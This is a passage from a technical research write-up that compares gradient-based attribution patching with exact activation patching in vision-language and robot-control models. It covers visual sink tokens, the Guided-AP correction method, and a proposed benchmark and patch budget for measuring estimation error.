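| InternVL3.5 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 22.2 | 37.4 | 41.1 | 82.3 | 53.1 |

Attribution patching ranked tokens best in all five models, so it is useful for finding a small set of tokens that can repair an answer. It was less consistent inside the vision encoder. It needed 14.6 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 25.3 for gradient length, but in Qwen3.5 it needed 22.6, compared with 14.8 for gradient length. Multiplying the gradient by the actual change made the ranking worse in Qwen3.5's encoder.

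High-norm tokens were poor candidates for repair. In LLaVA-1.5, restoring them first took twice as many tokens as restoring tokens in a random order. This fits the earlier finding that deleting visual sinks barely affects LLaVA's answers, and it suggests that blur and noise do most of their damage in other tokens. Ranking tokens by how much they changed also did worse than a random order in LLaVA-1.5, possibly because a long vector can change a lot with little effect after normalization.

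These counts don't measure how accurate the estimate is for any one token. The right ten tokens can rank first even if their scores are ten times too small, and a badly underestimated sink further down the list would not change the result. The experiment is also a lenient test for sinks. A sink that forms in both the clean and the degraded run has nearly the same vector in each, so restoring its clean vector leaves its constant part in place.

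Other researchers have measured exact effects in multimodal models without isolating sinks. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added strong noise to all visual tokens at the decoder's input and restored one model component at a time, in four model families that include LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patched nine models and found that patching only the last token, a common choice in language models, did not work, because visual information is spread over many image tokens. Patching all the image tokens reproduced 97% to 101% of the full effect in the LLaVA family but only 70% in Qwen2-VL. If the information is that spread out, most individual visual tokens will have very small effects, which a test must be precise enough to measure.

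Checking whether high scores fall on the object that a question asks about can't replace exact patching. *Where To Look?* (2026), which traced individual tokens in the vision encoders of multimodal models, found only a weak correlation between a token's causal effect and its position on the target object. Some tokens with strong effects lay elsewhere, so an attribution map that highlights the background could be right.

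### Attribution with mean visual embeddings

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used attribution patching to find attention heads that carry visual information to the text. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features, and wanted to find which heads drive a given feature. Some features respond to spatial relations such as "above" or "in front of".

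Their method compares two runs. One uses the original image, and the other replaces every visual token at the decoder's input with a single mean vector, calculated from 256 image-question pairs outside the target task. The score is the sum of the hidden vectors' projections onto the feature's direction, over the text positions after the image. They used attribution patching to estimate each head's effect on this score. They took absolute values at each text position before averaging, and then averaged over the 100 examples that activated the feature most strongly.

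They repeated the calculation with gradients from both runs, which few studies do. The two rankings of heads were similar but not identical. Their top three shared two heads for a feature that responds to "in front of", but only one for a feature in LLaVA-MORE that responds to "above".

Batra and colleagues then found that heads with high scores attended to relevant parts of the image, while heads with low scores generally did not. This makes the ranking plausible, but attention maps don't measure the heads' effects, and the team reported no exact patching of these heads. They did remove the features and saw accuracy on spatial questions drop, which tests the features but not the heads that the gradient selected.

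Taking absolute values adds another uncertainty. If a head's estimated effect is +0.4 at one text token and −0.4 at another, its net effect is zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.4. Heads that change the feature at individual tokens can therefore rank highly even if they don't change its total.

Replacing all visual tokens with one mean vector may also stop the usual visual sinks from forming. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens that later become sinks already resemble each other when they enter the decoder, and the replacement removes whatever sets them apart from other tokens. If so, some heads would change because their attention moved to other tokens, not because the image content was gone. Using separate means for future sinks and ordinary tokens would reduce this problem.

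### Two robot-control models with opposite results

The clearest comparison of estimated and exact effects in image-processing models comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two such models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both pass the output of a vision-language model to a separate transformer, the action module, which generates the movements.

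The researchers kept the images the same and changed the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, changing "left" to "right" or deleting the text. They then restored the original output of an attention layer in the action module and measured the change in the model's prediction error relative to a recorded demonstration. They computed attribution estimates from 10,000 recorded time steps and checked some of the layers with exact patching.

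| Correlation between estimated and exact effects | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (agreement in value) | 0.946 | 0.089 |
| Spearman (agreement in rank) | 0.972 | 0.097 |

In GR00T N1.7, the estimates are good enough to replace most exact measurements. In π0.5, they are useless for ranking layers, and neither the Spearman nor the Pearson correlation differs significantly from zero. Much of the error came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates for these instructions were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were negative and far larger in magnitude, roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251 but the Pearson correlation only to 0.097, so the estimated effect sizes were still wrong.

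The estimates for π0.5 were usually too small, but Wulff and Cangelosi describe the gap inconsistently, as largest in the early layers in one passage and as growing in the later layers in another. They suggest that saturation or a threshold could explain the wrong signs, but did not test this. The two models also differ in how the action module receives language, which is through separate cross-attention layers in GR00T N1.7 and through attention shared with the vision-language model in π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi did not test whether this difference affects the reliability of attribution patching, and conclude only that reliability depends on the model.

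These correlations were measured without patching any visual tokens, so they can't be assumed to hold for visual tokens. The π0.5 result is still a reason for caution. Its estimates for attention outputs were almost unrelated to the true values, although Nanda had found attribution patching reliable for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Because the error couldn't be detected from the estimates alone, researchers need some exact measurements in each new model.

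### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Exact measurements can do more than confirm individual estimates. Zhang and colleagues observed that many attribution errors within one prompt have the same sign, so measuring a few of them helps to correct the others. Their method, Guided-AP, has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and measure a small random sample from each group exactly.
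3. Take the median error in this sample and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

In the main experiments, the sample had 64 components and the whole budget was 256 measurements per layer. If Δ̂ᵢ is the original estimate for component i, the corrected estimate is

Δ̂ᵢ + median over the sample of (Δⱼ − Δ̂ⱼ)

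Suppose five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. Their median is 0.03, so an unmeasured estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.13. The single extreme error raises the mean to 0.124, which would have shifted the unmeasured estimates too far. In tests on the same measurements, the median beat the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

On feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error on three tasks was 17% to 26% lower than that of a baseline with the same running time, which replaces the largest estimates with exact measurements and leaves the others unchanged. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. On the name task in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reached an error of 0.94% in 2.1 seconds per layer, while the baseline needed 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds to get below 1%. On a subject-verb agreement task, however, the baseline needed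 only 32 measurements to get below 1%, and Guided-AP was slower.

The sample needs to be random. Zhang and colleagues also tried shifting the estimates by the median error of the components with the largest estimates, which avoids the need for a separate sample. This increased the error in eight of nine combinations and nearly doubled it on two tasks in Gemma-2-9B. The errors of components with large estimates are evidently not representative of the rest.

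A second version of the method corrects averages over many prompts. It measures attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, calculates each head's average error, and adds that to its average estimate on new prompts. For factual questions, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with no correction. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 52%, probably because the calibration favoured cases with large estimates. Where the correction helped, it saved computation overall only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

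All these results are for neurons and attention heads in text-only models. For visual tokens, the version that works within one prompt is more promising. An attention head is the same component in every prompt, but the visual token at position 400 shows something different in every image, so a correction learned for that position would have little meaning on a new image.

Sinks need separate treatment even within one image. Suppose removing a sink changes the score by −2, but the gradient estimate is 0.01. Adding a correction of 0.03 from ordinary tokens gives 0.04, which is no better. Guided-AP's last step would not help either, because it selects the components with the largest estimates, and this sink's estimate is among the smallest. A version for visual tokens should therefore select the sinks by their norms, measure each sink's effect exactly, and use the random sample to correct only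 the ordinary tokens.

### A benchmark for sink tokens

Some questions about images can be answered without seeing the image, so it makes sense for a benchmark to start by keeping only those that the model answers correctly with the image and wrongly with a plain grey one. The score can be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a plausible wrong one, at the position where the model answers.

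To compare sinks with other tokens, the researcher should replace both kinds with the vector of a randomly chosen ordinary visual token from the same layer in another image. For a sink, this removes the constant part. A second test replaces each of the same sinks with the average of sinks from other images, which keeps the constant part and should give a small error if the normalization formulas are right.

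Visual tokens lose influence with depth, so the choice of layer matters. Bhutani and colleagues restored all the clean image tokens at successive decoder layers and recorded the depth beyond which this recovered less than half of the answers recovered by restoring them at the input. The limit was around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. Beyond that depth, the text tokens have already taken up the image information used for the answer, and the exact effects of most ordinary visual tokens will be close to zero. The limit is less informative about sinks, because a sink can hold the same constant for the clean and degraded images.

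After detecting the sinks from plots of norms, sink coordinates and attention, the researcher should keep the other tokens in the top 2% by norm as a separate group, to test whether a large norm is enough to cause errors.

Many multimodal models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. The exact effect of a single visual token may be smaller than that and be lost in rounding, so the benchmark should run in 32-bit precision. Replacing a token with its own vector should change nothing, and restoring every visual token at the decoder's input should reproduce the original answer. If either check fails, the program is probably patching the wrong place.

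For each patch, the benchmark needs estimates from both expansion points:

Δ̂₁ = ∇M(a) · δ and Δ̂₂ = ∇M(a + δ) · δ

A single backward pass through the original run gives Δ̂₁ for every token and layer. The gradient for Δ̂₂ comes from a run in which only one token has changed, so it needs a backward pass for every patch. This is practical here because the exact measurement already includes the forward pass. Averaging the two estimates gives the exact effect when the curvature is constant, but it can be badly wrong at a sink. In the earlier two-coordinate normalization example, the estimates are 0.014 and 49.5, so their average is 24.8, but the true change is 0.986. In the saturated attention example, the average is −0.07 and the true change is −0.986.

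The benchmark should report these measures separately for sinks and ordinary tokens:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | Sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute exact effects | How far off the estimates are overall |
| Typical ratio | Median of estimate divided by exact effect | Whether estimates tend to be too small or too large |
| Sign agreement | Share of tokens whose estimate and exact effect have the same sign | Whether the estimate gets the direction right |
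| Rank agreement | Spearman correlation, and overlap between the top tokens in both rankings | Whether the estimate finds the most important tokens |

The ratio and the sign are meaningless when the exact effect is nearly zero. The benchmark should compute both only on tokens whose exact effects are clearly above the rounding error, and report how many tokens it excludes.

### How one sink distorts a correlation

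Many comparisons report a single correlation over all components, which can be badly misleading when the data include sinks. The next table shows invented effects for five ordinary tokens and one sink, with estimates from two methods.

| Token | Exact effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
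| Ordinary 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sink | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| **Pearson correlation, all six tokens** | | −0.60 | 0.99 |
| **Pearson correlation, ordinary tokens only** | | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Method A scores every ordinary token perfectly but misses the sink, and its overall correlation is negative. Method B ranks the ordinary tokens in reverse order, but its correlation is still 0.99 because the sink lies so far from the other points that it almost entirely determines the result.

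The Spearman correlation uses only ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. With six tokens, it is 0.14 for method A and −0.14 for method B. With many tokens, the sinks can have too little influence on the correlation for it to reveal errors in their ranking. Suppose an image has 1,200 visual tokens, and the five with the largest effects are sinks. If a method ranks the other 1,195 tokens perfectly but puts the sinks last, its Spearman correlation is still 0.975. Measuring the overlap between the method's top five tokens and the true top five reveals the failure, because the overlap is zero.

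### Spending 300 exact patches

Patching every token at every layer would take 33,600 exact patches, so 300 would cover less than 1% of them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a reasonable plan is to run 100 patches at each of three layers, such as 3, 8 and 12. Massive activations appear at layers 4 and 5 in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, so layer 3 would show the same tokens before they acquire high norms. If the plots show that visual sinks form much later, as they do in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, at least one of the three layers has to come after that point.

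Suppose that 10 of the 1,200 visual tokens are sinks. The researcher could then divide the patches at each layer as follows:

| Tokens and replacement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Each of the 10 sinks, replaced with an ordinary token | 10 |
| Each of the 10 sinks, replaced with the average sink | 10 |
| All 10 sinks together, once with each replacement | 2 |
| A sample of the 60 ordinary tokens with the highest norms | 18 |
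| A sample of the other 1,130, with 20 from each of three norm bands | 60 |
| Total | 100 |

The two joint patches reveal whether the sinks can replace each other, as in attention self-repair.

The plan samples high-norm tokens more heavily, so the overall average error for ordinary tokens has to be corrected for this. Suppose the average absolute error is 0.05 among the 60 tokens with the highest norms and 0.01 among the other 1,130. A plain average over the 78 measured tokens gives 0.019, while weighting each group by its true size gives 0.012.

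The researcher can also use the 60 measurements in the last group to test Guided-AP. They can calculate the median error from half of the measurements, add it to the estimates for the other half, and check whether the corrected estimates are closer to the exact effects. In Gemma-2-9B, a sample of 32 neurons gave most of the benefit, so 30 tokens are a sensible first attempt.

If the model runs five forward passes per second and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the 300 patches and their second gradients take about three minutes per image-question pair. A hundred pairs would take five hours instead of nearly eight days.

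One image is not enough to judge the estimates at sinks. If the sign is right for 9 of 10 sinks, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%, even if the sinks are independent. Sinks in the same image probably have similar errors, so the interval should come from resampling whole images, as Bhutani and colleagues did. A researcher who is limited to 300 patches in total would learn more from ten images at one layer, with 30 patches each, than from one image at three layers.
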